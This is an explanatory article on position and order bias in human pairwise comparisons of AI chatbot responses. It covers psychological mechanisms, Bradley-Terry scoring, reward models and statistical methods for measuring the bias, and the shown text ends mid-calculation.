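# Position and presentation-order bias in human pairwise comparisons of responses

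## What is position bias in a pairwise comparison?

In a pairwise comparison, a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. Developers of AI chatbots collect many of these judgments to rank and train models. Position bias is any effect on the rater's choice that comes from where or when a response appears on the screen. If the bias favors one response, swapping the two would shift the advantage to the other.

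Suppose the prompt asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. Response X is a short numbered list, and Response Y is two paragraphs on why cold water and salt work. A thousand raters see X on the left and Y on the right, and another thousand from the same pool see the same responses with the sides swapped. Raters are randomly assigned to the two groups, and each must pick one response. The counts below are invented.

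| Layout | Raters choosing X | Raters choosing Y | Raters choosing the left response |
|---|---|---|---|
| X left, Y right | 600 | 400 | 600 |
| Y left, X right | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Both layouts | 1,100 | 900 | 1,100 |

The wording of X is the same in both rows, yet X gets a hundred fewer votes when it appears on the right. With groups this large, chance differences in who was assigned to each group probably don't explain the gap.

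Call the left slot the first position. Let p1 be the chance that a rater picks X when X is in the first position, and p2 the chance that a rater picks X when X is in the second. Here p1 is 0.60 and p2 is 0.50. The position effect is the difference between them:

D = p1 − p2 = 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

The average of p1 and p2, 55%, is X's order-free win rate, which is the share of choices X gets when both layouts are equally common. Calculating D for Y gives the same value, since raters pick Y 50% of the time when it is on the left and 40% when it is on the right. D therefore describes the pair in a given layout rather than either response alone.

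A related figure is the first-pick share, the fraction of decided comparisons that the first position wins. The response in first position wins with probability p1 when it is X and 1 − p2 when it is Y. If both orders are equally common, the first-pick share is the average of these two probabilities, 0.5 + D/2, which is 55% in the example. X's win rate in the example is also 55%, but only by coincidence. If p1 were 0.75 and p2 were 0.65, X's win rate would be 70% and the first-pick share would still be 55%.

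D can be negative. If raters had picked X 50% of the time on the left and 60% on the right, D would be −10 points and the first-pick share 45%. D is also a net figure, so opposite position preferences cancel out. If one rater in five always picked the left response, one in five always picked the right, and the rest ignored position, D would be zero even though two in five choices depended only on position.

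*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes the voting screen of Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes. The screen has four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. Only the first two produce a decided comparison. The formula 0.5 + D/2 holds for data like these only if p1 and p2 also exclude the "tie" and "both are bad" votes, and the two orders supply equal numbers of decided comparisons.

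### Four meanings of "first"

For most English speakers the left-hand answer about the shirt would also be the one they read first. It would probably carry the label A, and its button would probably sit on the left as well. Those are separate properties of a response, and any of them could affect a choice:

- being read first
- being on the left, or at the top
- carrying the label A or 1
- needing the easier click or key

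In most interfaces, several of these vary together. On Chatbot Arena, "Model A" is the left answer, so side and label always change together. The public voting log that Chen and colleagues analyse includes the two models, the verdict, a scrambled voter identifier, the time, the language of the prompt and the length of each answer for each vote. An analyst can tell from the log which model was Model A, but these fields don't show which answer the voter read first. A reader used to Arabic or Hebrew may well have started on the right.

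*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool built into a code editor that shows two suggested pieces of code, one above the other. The programmer accepts the top one with Tab and the bottom one with Shift+Tab. The designers randomised the order of the suggestions so that a preference for the top or bottom would not distort the model rankings, but the top suggestion always has the simpler key press. A preference for the top in data of this kind could come from the position, the key, or reading downwards, and the votes alone are not enough to separate these causes.

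The same designers removed two other differences between the two suggestions. They held back the faster suggestion until the slower one was ready, so neither model benefited from being faster. They also repeated the first line of code in the top suggestion, because people in pilot studies were confused when the two slots looked different.

The effects of side and effort are easier to separate in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics study in which volunteers watch two animations and press the left or right arrow key to choose the better one. Each key matches a side of the screen, and neither takes noticeably more effort to press.

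Separating reading order from side requires a record of what raters read and when. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, blur all the text on the screen, and raters uncover it by moving the mouse over it. The interface logs every movement, and a visit to the prompt or to a response counts as reading only if it lasts at least a second. The software also randomly assigns the two responses to left and right, so an analyst can examine what happened when a rater began with the right-hand response. Other designs could separate the remaining pairs of properties, for instance by putting the label B on the left or by showing the responses one after the other in the same part of the screen.

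These points limit what a measurement of D describes, but they don't make it wrong. An effect measured on a side-by-side screen may not carry over to a stacked one.

Primacy and recency are older terms from psychology that refer only to order in time. Primacy is a bias toward the item a person saw first, and recency is a bias toward the item they saw last. When raters read each response once, in slot order, primacy makes D positive and recency makes it negative. A preference for the left side of the screen is neither, unless raters also read the left response first. The terms are also harder to apply to side-by-side screens, because a rater can go back. Someone who reads left, then right, then left again has seen the left response both first and last.

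### Inconsistency and real differences in quality

People who compare the same two items twice do not always pick the same winner. In the model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, this happens because the impression an item makes varies from one occasion to the next (Cattelan, 2012, *Models for Paired Comparison Data*). Selecting the wrong item by accident can also change the recorded winner.

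Random inconsistency of this sort does not change D. Suppose 80% of raters prefer X regardless of its position, and one in ten recorded choices is wrong. X then wins 74% of the time (0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10) on either side. The errors move the win rate toward 50%, but D is still zero, whereas position bias would make the left and right win rates differ.

Researchers check a rater's consistency by showing them the same pair again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days to judge response pairs they had already judged, with their earlier choices hidden. The proportion of choices that match is the intra-rater reliability. High reliability does not rule out position bias, because a rater who always picks the left response will make the same choice every time a pair is shown in its original layout. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which tests AI models as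 judges of political statements, therefore checks consistency by repeating identical requests and checks position bias separately by reversing the order.

Position can also be confused with quality. Suppose a company always puts its new model on the left and its old one on the right, and the left response wins 62% of the time. The new model might be better, with a true win rate of 62% and no position effect. Or the models might be close to equal, with the new model's true win rate at 52% and a D of 20 points, so that it wins 62% of the time on the left and 42% on the right. The company has only observed p1, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations by collecting more votes in the same layout. *JEV versus LLMs* raises this problem about earlier published models that ran each pair in a single order, because a departure from an even split then mixes position bias with any real imbalance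 between the slots.

The usual remedy is counterbalancing, which means showing each response, or each source of responses, equally often in each position. The shirt experiment balances each response, because both texts appear on both sides. A live site like Chatbot Arena generates new answers to each visitor's prompt and usually gets one vote on them, so it can only balance the models that wrote them.

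Many studies randomly choose which model's response appears on the left in each comparison instead of fixing the split in advance. Over 1,000 comparisons, a given model will usually appear on the left between 470 and 530 times, which is close enough to even for most purposes. Over 20 comparisons, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 7 occurs about one time in four.

When each response appears first equally often, a rater who always picks the first text gives every response a win rate of exactly 50%, as *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) points out in a study of AI selectors. A 50% win rate can therefore mean either that two responses are equally good or that the rater chose by position alone.

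### From comparisons to scores

Many interfaces ask raters how strongly they prefer one response, on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that developers commonly reduce this rating to a binary signal before training, with one response labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". A slight preference that was decided by position is then recorded the same way as a strong one.

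The result is a preference dataset. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes each entry as a triple of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. The triple doesn't record which side of the screen each response appeared on, so nobody can estimate D from the dataset afterwards unless the layout was saved in a separate field. A "chosen" response may also be wrong, because the choice shows only which of the two the rater thought better.

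To turn many such choices into scores, researchers most often use the Bradley-Terry model. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo first described it in 1928, for chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it independently in 1952, according to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. Each item i has a score s_i, and the chance that it beats item j depends only on the difference between their scores:

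P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance, which is X's order-free win rate over Y, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Adding the same amount to every score leaves these chances unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. Leads add up, so if X leads Y by 0.2 and Y leads a third response Z by 0.3, then X leads Z by 0.5 and should win 62% of the time, even if no rater has compared X and Z. Analysts estimate the scores by finding the ones that make the recorded wins most probable.

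The plain formula has no term for position, so it allows only one probability that X beats Y. In the shirt example there are two, 60% when X is on the left and 50% when it is on the right. Fitted to the balanced data, the formula gives X a lead of 0.2. Fitted only to the raters who saw X on the left, it gives X a lead of about 0.4, so the fixed layout doubles the apparent gap between the same two texts. Statisticians can add an order term, g, for the advantage of the first position, much as they add one for home advantage in sport.

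Leaderboards apply the Bradley-Terry model directly. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) introduced the site as a way to rank language models from crowdsourced pairwise votes. The site, now called Arena, still uses the votes to compute Bradley-Terry ratings, according to its *FAQ*. It counts only votes cast while the models are anonymous. The basic calculation in the site's published code, LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, needs only one column for model A, one for model B and one for the winner.

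A reward model applies the same formula to individual responses. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score for a prompt and a response. Training adjusts the model so that chosen responses score above rejected ones. Lambert gives the penalty for each pair as the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry chance that the chosen response wins. If the chosen response scores 0.5 higher, that chance is 62% and the penalty is 0.47. If it scores 0.5 lower, the chance is 38% and the penalty is 0.97.

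Developers then use the reward model to train another language model, or to pick the best of several responses that model has written. Its scores replace the raters' judgments, and cover far more responses than any group of raters could. Whatever influenced the raters' original choices can also affect these scores. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) found that an evaluator that reads both replies together can learn to prefer whichever comes first.

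## Why would order change which of two items a person prefers?

Psychologists have studied order effects for more than 160 years, mostly with weights, sounds, pictures and consumer goods rather than long texts. Some of their explanations predict an advantage for the first item, some predict an advantage for the last, and others predict that the advantage will switch when the items are bad rather than good. More than one of these effects may influence the same rater.

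### Unequal weights for the earlier and later item

In 1860 Gustav Fechner noticed that when people lifted two weights in turn, the order affected which one they judged heavier. This effect, called the time-order error, occurs even when the two items are physically equal. Later researchers also found it in hearing, vision and taste, according to *A perceptual glitch in serial perception generates temporal distortions*. The error is positive if a person overestimates the first item relative to the second, and negative if they overestimate the second.

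The psychologist Åke Hellström explains the error with his sensation-weighting model. A person who has just lifted the second weight has only a memory of the first. Where that memory is vague, the person fills it in with a sense of how heavy such objects usually are, which Hellström calls the reference level. The first weight therefore seems closer to the usual weight than it was. The same happens to the second weight, but often less, because the sensation is fresher.

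Hellström, Patching and Rammsayer (2020), in *Sensation weighting in duration discrimination*, give the model as a formula. In simpler symbols, without its scale factor and with one reference level for both items, it is:

d = [w1·q1 + (1 − w1)·r] − [w2·q2 + (1 − w2)·r] + b

Here d is how much better (or heavier, or longer) the first item seems than the second. The person's impressions of the two items are q1 and q2, their weights are w1 and w2, and the reference level is r. The last term, b, is a fixed bias toward one answer.

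Suppose a rater scores responses out of 10 and has a reference level of 5. The rater gives the first response a weight of 0.6 and the second a weight of 0.9, and b is zero. In each row of this invented example, the two responses are equally good.

| Quality of both responses | First response seems | Second response seems | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.8 | 7.7 | Second, by 0.9 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | Neither |
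| 2 | 3.2 | 2.3 | First, by 0.9 |

For two items of equal quality q, the formula reduces to d = (w1 − w2)(q − r) + b. If b is zero and the second item has more weight, the rater leans toward the second of two good items and the first of two bad ones. If the first item has more weight, both preferences reverse.

Hellström and colleagues tested the model on judgments of time. In one experiment, students judged which of two intervals was longer, with flashes of red light marking the start and end of each. For intervals of about a second, the fitted weight of the first interval was 60% of the second's. For intervals of about a tenth of a second, the first had roughly 15% more weight than the second, though the statistical evidence for that reversal was weaker. The researchers then mixed shorter and longer intervals within one block of trials, which should move the reference level, and the time-order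 error shifted as the model predicted. If raters judge responses in a similar way, the order effect on a given pair could depend on the quality of the responses they had recently read.

The same pattern occurs in matters of taste. Englund and Hellström (2013), in *Beware how you compare*, describe a 1967 experiment by Koh in which listeners tended to prefer the second of two pleasant musical excerpts and the first of two unpleasant ones. The size of the effect varied linearly with the excerpts' pleasantness. In Hellström's *Time-Order Effects for Aesthetic Preference*, participants chose between two color patterns or two jingles presented one after the other. The second item had more weight, and participants leaned toward it on average. Hellström attributes this to a low reference level, which perhaps reflected the dull background against which the items appeared. Most of the items would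 then count as good.

The weights seem to be more even when both items are in view. Students who saw two color patterns side by side for less than a second gave the left and right patterns about equal weight on average. Long responses fall in between, since a rater has to read one before the other but can go back. Englund and Hellström make a similar point about printed words, which people read at their own pace.

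The constant order term g that statisticians add to the Bradley-Terry model cannot capture this kind of reversal, because it gives the first position the same advantage in score whether the responses are excellent or terrible. As Englund and Hellström point out, it can describe a bias toward the first item or toward the second, but not one that changes with quality.

### Which item the rater compares with the other

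People more readily say that a son looks like his father than that a father looks like his son. The psychologist Amos Tversky called the item being compared (here, the son) the subject, and the item it is compared to (the father) the referent. In his 1977 account, people pay more attention to the subject, so features that only the subject has affect the judgment more than features that only the referent has. This would explain why participants in the 1970s judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea. They knew more distinctive things about China, and these reduced the perceived similarity more when China was the subject.

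David Houston, Steven Sherman and other psychologists extended the idea from similarity to preference. In their account, which Englund and Hellström summarize, features that the two items share cancel out because they don't help anyone choose. The person then checks the referent for each of the subject's remaining features, but doesn't check the subject for the referent's. As a result, the subject seems to have more unique features even when both items have the same number.

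Suppose a rater reads Response X about the wine stain and then checks Response Y against it. Both recommend cold water and salt, so that advice favors neither. Y also explains why salt works and how long to leave it, and the rater notices that X does neither. X has two strengths of its own, a clear layout and a warning about tumble dryers, but the rater is not looking for them, so Y seems better. If the responses instead differed in their mistakes, with two in each, the rater would notice Y's mistakes and prefer X.

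In this example the second response is the subject. Hodges, in *Reasons for the Referent*, writes that this is what studies usually find, with the second option's unmatched features having a disproportionate influence on preference. Her participants rated pairs of student government candidates and pairs of college courses. Some pairs shared their good features and differed in their bad ones, and others shared their bad features and differed in their good ones. The effect was smaller when participants listed reasons for their feelings about the options before rating them. Writing a justification might therefore also help people who compare AI responses, but probably only if they write it before they choose.

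The wording of a question can also decide which item is the subject. "Is tennis more exciting than soccer or less exciting?" makes tennis the subject. In *Asking comparative questions*, Wänke, Schwarz and Noelle-Neumann (1995) reported four studies of such questions with 118 students and 617 other adults. Reversing the direction of the comparison sometimes changed which item respondents ranked higher.

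Englund and Hellström tried to separate the effect of wording from the effect of layout. In an earlier study, they had printed two words at opposite margins of a page, and students chose a statement such as "apple I like more than pear." The students tended to prefer the left-hand word when both words named something attractive, and the right-hand word when both named something unpleasant, such as a headache and a stomach ache. The layout could have caused this, but so could the sentence, which makes the left-hand word the subject.

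In the first experiment of a 2013 paper, 168 students judged 24 pairs of words shown side by side, marking an arrow that pointed to the word they preferred instead of completing a sentence. The effect of attractiveness disappeared, and the fitted weights for the left and right words were almost identical, at 0.756 and 0.761. In the second experiment, 174 students completed the original sentences, but with one word printed above the other. The effect returned, with a weight of 0.72 for the upper word and 0.65 for the lower one.

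Two pairs from the second experiment show the reversal. On a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, students preferred sea blue to forest green by 0.72 points when forest green was the lower word, but by only 0.29 when it was the upper word. Wasps instead did better as the lower word, where students preferred them to mosquitoes by 0.47 points. When wasps were the upper word, students preferred mosquitoes by 0.27.

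The effect occurred in both layouts when students completed a sentence, but not in the left-right layout when they marked arrows. The comparison is not quite complete, because no group judged vertically stacked words with arrows. Englund and Hellström also cite a 1996 study by Wänke in which interviewers varied wording and word order separately. Wording affected people's answers, but word order alone did not.

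On this evidence, "Which response is better?" should produce a weaker effect than "Is Response A better or worse than Response B?", because the first question doesn't make either response the subject. A rater could still consistently compare in one direction without being prompted to, for example by always checking the second response against the first. This makes the theory hard to test, because a researcher can conclude that whichever response gained must have been the subject. Englund and Hellström warn against this circular reasoning. They recommend also having participants rate each item separately, then using those ratings to estimate how much weight each position had in the comparison.

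AI judges can show a similar reversal. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) tested three small language models from 2024 on pairs of résumés and pairs of paint colors at four levels of quality. The models tended to choose the first of two strong options and the second of two weak ones. Yin and colleagues describe this pattern as apparently unique to language models, but Englund and Hellström's students leaned the same way when they completed sentences about apples and headaches.

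### Memory and first impressions

An item could also benefit from being first or last even if people don't compare the items feature by feature. Carney and Banaji (2012), in *First Is Best*, argue that people automatically prefer whatever they encounter first, but that careful thought can override this preference.

In one experiment, a researcher approached 207 adults sitting alone at a Boston train station and placed two similar pieces of bubble gum on a clipboard, one just after the other. The researcher varied which brand came first and which side it was on, so neither could explain an overall advantage for the first piece. Among people who had to choose within about a second, 62% took the first piece and 38% took the second, a position effect (D) of 24 points. Among people who had time to think, 51% took the first piece.

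The study is weaker evidence for the role of deliberation than it appears from those two percentages. Carney and Banaji tested each group separately and did not test the difference between them. Judging by the reported numbers, the hurried group had about 113 people and the other about 94. At those sizes, the 95% confidence interval for the 11-point difference runs from roughly −3 to 24 points, so chance could explain the difference.

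Their other two experiments used the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly a person can pair names or faces with words such as "best" and "worst." In one, 123 participants saw pairs of salespeople and pairs of teams, viewing each option for 30 seconds, and were quicker to associate the first option with good words. In the other, 31 participants saw photographs of two men in prison for the same violent crimes, and more readily associated the first man with being the better candidate for parole. Carney and Banaji included this experiment to check whether being first only strengthens a person's reaction. If it did, the first prisoner should have done worse.

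Participants in both experiments also reported their preferences directly, and order had no significant effect on those answers. A rater who reads two responses and thinks before choosing is more like these participants, or the people who had time to think about the gum, than like someone choosing a piece within a second. *First Is Best* therefore gives little reason to expect a first-position advantage among careful raters.

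A much older study found an advantage at the other end. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that they had asked shoppers to judge the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when the interviewers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson thought that shoppers might have a habit of looking around before they commit, which would favor items they reach later, but the experiment did not test this. The results suggest that asking raters why they chose a response is a poor way to detect position bias.

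Other experiments have produced both patterns. In *Order in Choice Effects of Serial Position on Preferences*, Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues had people taste two to five wines one at a time and then pick the best. They found a large advantage for the first wine.

Timing may explain some of the disagreement. In *Human–AI collaboration* (2026), participants met two AI agents in turn and chose the one they preferred. Those who completed a questionnaire before choosing tended to prefer the first agent, while those who chose before the questionnaire tended to prefer the second. The second agent may have been fresher in memory when people chose right away, and the questionnaire may have removed this advantage. Asking raters about accuracy, tone and style before they choose an overall winner might have a similar effect.

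Expectations can matter as well as memory. *Better than expected* found that participants chose the first option more often when it was better than they had come to expect, and less often when it was worse. This is another way the direction of order bias could depend on quality. A good first response could benefit from exceeding a rater's expectations, but the same response might gain nothing if the rater had just read several excellent ones.

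### Choosing without a preference

Sometimes a rater sees no difference between two responses but still has to pick one. In the indecision model of psychologists Miguel García-Pérez and Rocío Alcalá-Quintana, a person guesses in this situation. A habit of guessing one side or one key would then look like a preference for that position. Raters who have not read the responses may also guess this way, but out of low effort rather than indecision.

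In the wine-stain experiment, X won 60% of the time on the left and 50% on the right. Undecided raters could produce this difference without anyone's preference changing. Suppose 45% of raters prefer X, 35% prefer Y, and 20% can't decide. If three-quarters of the undecided raters choose the left response, X wins 60% of the time on the left (45% + 15%) and 50% on the right (45% + 5%).

In this simple version, D = u(2h − 1), where u is the share of undecided raters and h is the share of those raters who choose the response shown first. D should be close to zero when one response is much better than the other, because few raters will be undecided.

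Only a real change in judgment, not indecision, can lead a rater to choose a worse response. Yin and colleagues illustrate this with two options worth 5.0 and 5.1 to the judge, and a bonus of 0.2 for coming first. Whichever option comes first wins, so the better one loses half the time. If the judge valued the two equally and used position only to break the tie, it would never pick a worse option. The stockings experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because its four pairs were identical and no choice could be worse than another.

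Researchers disagree about how much of the time-order error comes from guessing. Hellström and colleagues write that García-Pérez, Alcalá-Quintana and a few others see a bias in the answers as its main cause, while most current researchers favor an explanation based on perception and thought. One piece of evidence for the majority view is that, in experiments, the error stayed almost the same whether people judged the first item against the second or the second against the first. If the error came from a simple habit of giving a particular answer, reversing the question should have changed it.

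Unequal weighting of the two items and a lean toward one answer can operate together. In experiments where students had to choose the longer of two time intervals, Hellström and colleagues estimated a lean toward answering "first interval longer." This lean was equivalent to about 3.5% of the interval's length, separate from the effect of unequal weights.

A tie button, like the one on Chatbot Arena, should remove most of the bias that comes from indecision if raters press it when they are unsure. It should do much less to reduce bias from unequal weights or the direction of comparison. Order effects also occur in preference experiments that let participants answer "cannot decide," so forced guessing does not fully explain them.

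### Leftward attention and reading direction

Healthy adults tend to slightly overestimate the length of the left half of a horizontal line. Psychologists call this pseudoneglect, and a common explanation is that the right half of the brain, which handles the left side of the visual field, has a larger role in spatial attention. The habit of scanning from left to right, which many people learn from reading, may also contribute to a leftward bias. Such a bias could affect choice, since some experiments suggest people value an item more when they attend to it.

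There is limited direct evidence that a leftward bias determines which item people prefer. Rodway and Schepman (2020), in *A leftward bias for the arrangement of consumer items*, showed people the same two products in mirror-image arrangements. People preferred the arrangement with the more attractive product on the left and, when asked which they liked least, tended to pick the one with that product on the right. However, they were judging how the pair looked rather than choosing between the products, and a third experiment found no effect on what people intended to buy.

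The side on which each option appears can also affect decisions about money. In *The order of information processing alters economic gain-loss framing effects*, participants chose between a gamble and a certain outcome. People often choose differently when a researcher describes the same outcomes as gains instead of losses. Swapping the sides of the two options changed the size of this effect, rather than simply making participants favor the left option.

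Two of the experiments already described count against a strong leftward bias. Englund and Hellström's students gave left and right words equal weight when they marked arrows, and Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers favored the stockings on the right.

Reading direction may matter more because it determines which response a person reads first. It also affects how people arrange events in space. In a 2010 study by Orly Fuhrman and Lera Boroditsky, English speakers placed earlier events on the left, while Hebrew speakers placed them on the right. If Hebrew readers also start with the right-hand response, a bias toward the response they read first would favor the right, while a bias from the visual field would still favor the left. Comparing the two groups could help separate these explanations.

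### Predictions for long responses side by side

These effects could be stronger or weaker for long responses than for gum, jingles and single words. A rater may read several hundred words of one response before starting the other, which leaves more time to forget the first. The rater can also reread, and two responses usually differ in more ways than two pieces of gum.

None of the experiments in this section tested pairs of long texts side by side, so every prediction in the table is an inference. Unless the table says otherwise, the predictions assume that the rater reads the left response first.

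| Mechanism | Position that should gain (inference) | What should change the effect (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal weights, with more weight on the second response | Right if both responses are good, left if both are bad | Rereading the left response should reduce it |
| Direction of comparison, with the right response checked against the left | Right if the responses differ in their strengths, left if they differ in their faults | A question that makes the left response the subject should reverse it |
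| Automatic preference for the first item | Left | Time to think should reduce it |
| Fresher memory of the last item | Right | Other questions between reading and choosing should reduce or reverse it |
| First response better or worse than expected | Left after a pleasant surprise, right after a disappointment | The quality of recent responses should alter it |
| Indecision | Whichever side the rater habitually picks | A tie button or a clear difference in quality should reduce it |
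| Leftward visual attention | Left, whichever response the rater reads first | Starting with the right response should not reverse it |
| Reading direction | Neither by itself, but it decides which response comes first | Effects of reading order should switch sides for people who start on the right |

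## How can position bias be measured from a set of comparisons?

The mechanisms above disagree about which position should gain, so any measure of position bias has to allow for a lean in either direction. Several methods can do this even if each rater judges each pair only once. (Showing a rater the same pair again with the sides swapped is a separate method.)

### The first-pick share

In a study of loudspeaker sound, 39 listeners compared eight audio formats two at a time and chose the more "enveloping" sound, the one that seemed to wrap around them more. For each pair, about half the listeners heard one format first and the rest heard the other first. Adding up the counts in Wickelmaier's *Multi-Attribute Probabilistic Choice Models* (2009) gives 491 wins for the first sound in 1,092 comparisons, a first-pick share of 45%. D is therefore about −10 points, a lean toward the second sound.

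If position had no effect, the first sound would win about half the time. The standard error of a share near 50% is 0.5/√n, where n is the number of decided comparisons. Here it is 1.5 percentage points, so 45% is 3.3 standard errors below an even split. Chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, less than once in a thousand studies.

The same standard error tells a researcher how many comparisons to collect. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the observed share must be at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. For an 80% chance of getting such a result, the true share has to be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.80 in total. If d is the true departure from 0.5, then d = 2.80 × 0.5/√n, which rearranges to:

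n = 1.96/d²

| First-pick share | Departure d | Position effect D | Decided comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% or 49% | 1 point | 2 points either way | 19,600 |
| 53% or 47% | 3 points | 6 points either way | about 2,180 |
| 55% or 45% | 5 points | 10 points either way | about 785 |

Ties don't count toward n, so if a quarter of votes are ties, a study that needs 785 decided comparisons has to collect about 1,050. Small studies can miss a sizable bias. With 1,000 decided comparisons and a first-pick share of 50%, the 95% confidence interval for D runs from about −6 to 6 points.

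These calculations assume that the comparisons are independent. Cattelan notes that this is reasonable when a different person makes each comparison, but less so when one person makes many. If 20 raters make 100 comparisons each, and their personal first-pick rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the standard error of the overall share is about 2.5 points instead of 1.1. The 2,000 comparisons then give only about as much precision as 400 independent ones. A simple remedy is to calculate each rater's first-pick share and test whether the average of the 20 shares differs from 50%.

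Several judgments of the same prompt can cause a similar problem. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated AI judges that all compared the same responses. When 95% confidence intervals treated the judgments as independent, they contained the true win probability only 83% to 84% of the time. Intervals that grouped judgments by prompt contained it close to 95% of the time.

The test also requires each pair to appear about equally often in both orders. Showing each model equally often in each position is not enough. Suppose a strong model beats a middling one 73% of the time, the middling one beats a weak one 73% of the time, and the strong one beats the weak one 88% of the time. Suppose also that a site always shows strong before middling, middling before weak, and weak before strong. Every model appears first in half of its comparisons, yet the first-pick share is almost 53% even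 without position bias. Choosing the order at random for every comparison avoids this.

### Pairs of identical responses

Food companies sometimes serve people two samples of the same product, called a placebo pair, and ask which they prefer. Neither sample can be better, so if the first wins clearly more or less than half of the decided votes, position is the likely cause. The test and sample-size formula are the same as before.

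Hunt (1993), in *Effect of product branding, age and sex of rater*, describes a 1956 experiment in which Mitchell used four pairs of whiskey, ranging from identical to very different. Overall, tasters favored the first whiskey in a pair. This preference was strongest for the identical pair and not statistically significant for the most different pair.

In 1969 Day ran a smaller version with two pairs of food products. He found no order effect for a pair with obvious differences, and only a statistically insignificant lean for an identical pair. But only 85 people took each test, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a bias only if it produces a split of about 65 to 35. Day's result is therefore compatible both with Mitchell's and with no bias.

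An identical pair probably overstates the bias that indecision causes on ordinary pairs, because no rater has a reason to choose either response. In the wine-stain example, one rater in five was undecided and D was 10 points. If every rater were undecided and three-quarters still chose the left response, D would be 50 points.

For other mechanisms, identical pairs could understate the bias. A rater who checks the second response against the first may overvalue strengths that only the second has. Identical responses have no such strengths, so this effect would disappear.

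People can easily see that two texts are identical, though they may not notice that two glasses contain the same whiskey. Some people who see identical texts may click without thinking, so a researcher could instead use lightly reworded responses, or two responses from the same model to the same prompt. One response may be better than the other, but if the software assigns them to positions at random, neither position gets the better response more often on average.

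In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs*, a majority of consumers reported a preference between samples that were meant to be the same, even though they could answer "no preference". These false preferences are not necessarily position bias. If 30% choose the first sample, 30% the second and 40% report no preference, most people have stated a false preference but D is zero.

Taste researchers mainly use these false preferences as a baseline. Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Paired Preference Tests*, describe comparing answers for a real pair with answers for a placebo pair of identical samples, to see whether they differ from what people would say if they had no preference. But the baseline is an estimate. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014), in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, found that an earlier test produced too many false positives unless the baseline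 came from a very large sample. Subtracting the position bias on identical pairs from the position bias on ordinary pairs has the same problem, and the two kinds of pair also differ in other ways.

### Different raters, opposite orders

A third method, used in the shirt example at the start, is to show the same two texts to different groups of raters in opposite orders. This measures the position effect for that pair.

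In Wickelmaier's audio study, none of the 19 listeners who heard ordinary stereo before a format called matrix upmixing chose stereo as more enveloping. Nine of the 20 who heard stereo second did, so D is −45 points for this pair. However, Wickelmaier picked this pair as an illustration, and among 28 pairs with about 20 listeners per order, some will look extreme by chance.

Using D to detect a 10-point effect for one pair with 80% power requires about 392 raters in each order, or 784 in total. Roughly the same number are needed to measure the first-pick share across a whole dataset, so most researchers would have to pool many pairs to estimate D.

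Two raters per pair are enough to measure position bias, one for each order. They might both choose X, both choose Y, both choose the response in first position, or both choose the one in second. The chance that both choose the first position is p1(1 − p2), and the chance that both choose the second is (1 − p1)p2. The difference is p1 − p2, which is D. In the shirt example, both raters would pick the left response 30% of the time and the right response 20% of the time, which gives the same 10-point difference as before.

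When two raters see the same pair in opposite orders, position bias appears only as an imbalance between cases where both choose the response they saw first and cases where both choose the one they saw second. The overall rate of disagreement is a poor measure of bias, because if raters ignored position and were evenly split between X and Y, two of them would still disagree half the time.

This method assumes that the two groups would have made the same choices on average if they had seen the same layout. Random assignment makes that assumption reasonable. But if the morning shift always sees X on the left and the evening shift always sees it on the right, any difference in taste between the shifts becomes part of D.

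### Adding an order term to the Bradley-Terry model

The first-pick share mixes close pairs, where position can easily change the winner, with lopsided pairs, where it rarely does. The Bradley-Terry model can separate the two. In its basic form, the log-odds that one response beats another equal the difference between their scores. With an order term g, they are:

logit P(first wins) = s_first − s_second + g

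Here logit P is the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P). A positive g means the first position has an advantage, and a negative g means the second does. Davidson and Beaver proposed this extension in 1977. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, write the position effect as a factor γ that multiplies the first item's odds, so g is the logarithm of γ.

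Before comparing published values, it helps to check which item a higher value favors. In Wickelmaier's version, a factor above 1 favors the second item, as does a positive order term in *Bayesian Paired Comparison with the bpcs package* (Mattos and Ramos, 2021).

For a single pair, a calculator is enough to fit the model. In a 1975 experiment by Beaver and Gokhale, 50 people lifted bottles filled with lead shot and chose the heavier of each pair. Wickelmaier, in *Elimination-by-Aspects Models*, gives these results for the 90-gram and 100-gram bottles:

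| First bottle | Chose 90 g | Chose 100 g | Log-odds that the first bottle wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 g | 6 | 44 | ln(6/44) = −1.99 |
| 100 g | 14 | 36 | ln(36/14) = 0.94 |

Let L be the heavier bottle's lead in score. When the 90-gram bottle comes first, the model gives −L + g = −1.99. When the 100-gram bottle comes first, it gives L + g = 0.94. Adding the two equations cancels L:

2g = −1.99 + 0.94 = −1.05, so g = −0.52

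Subtracting the first equation from the second cancels g:

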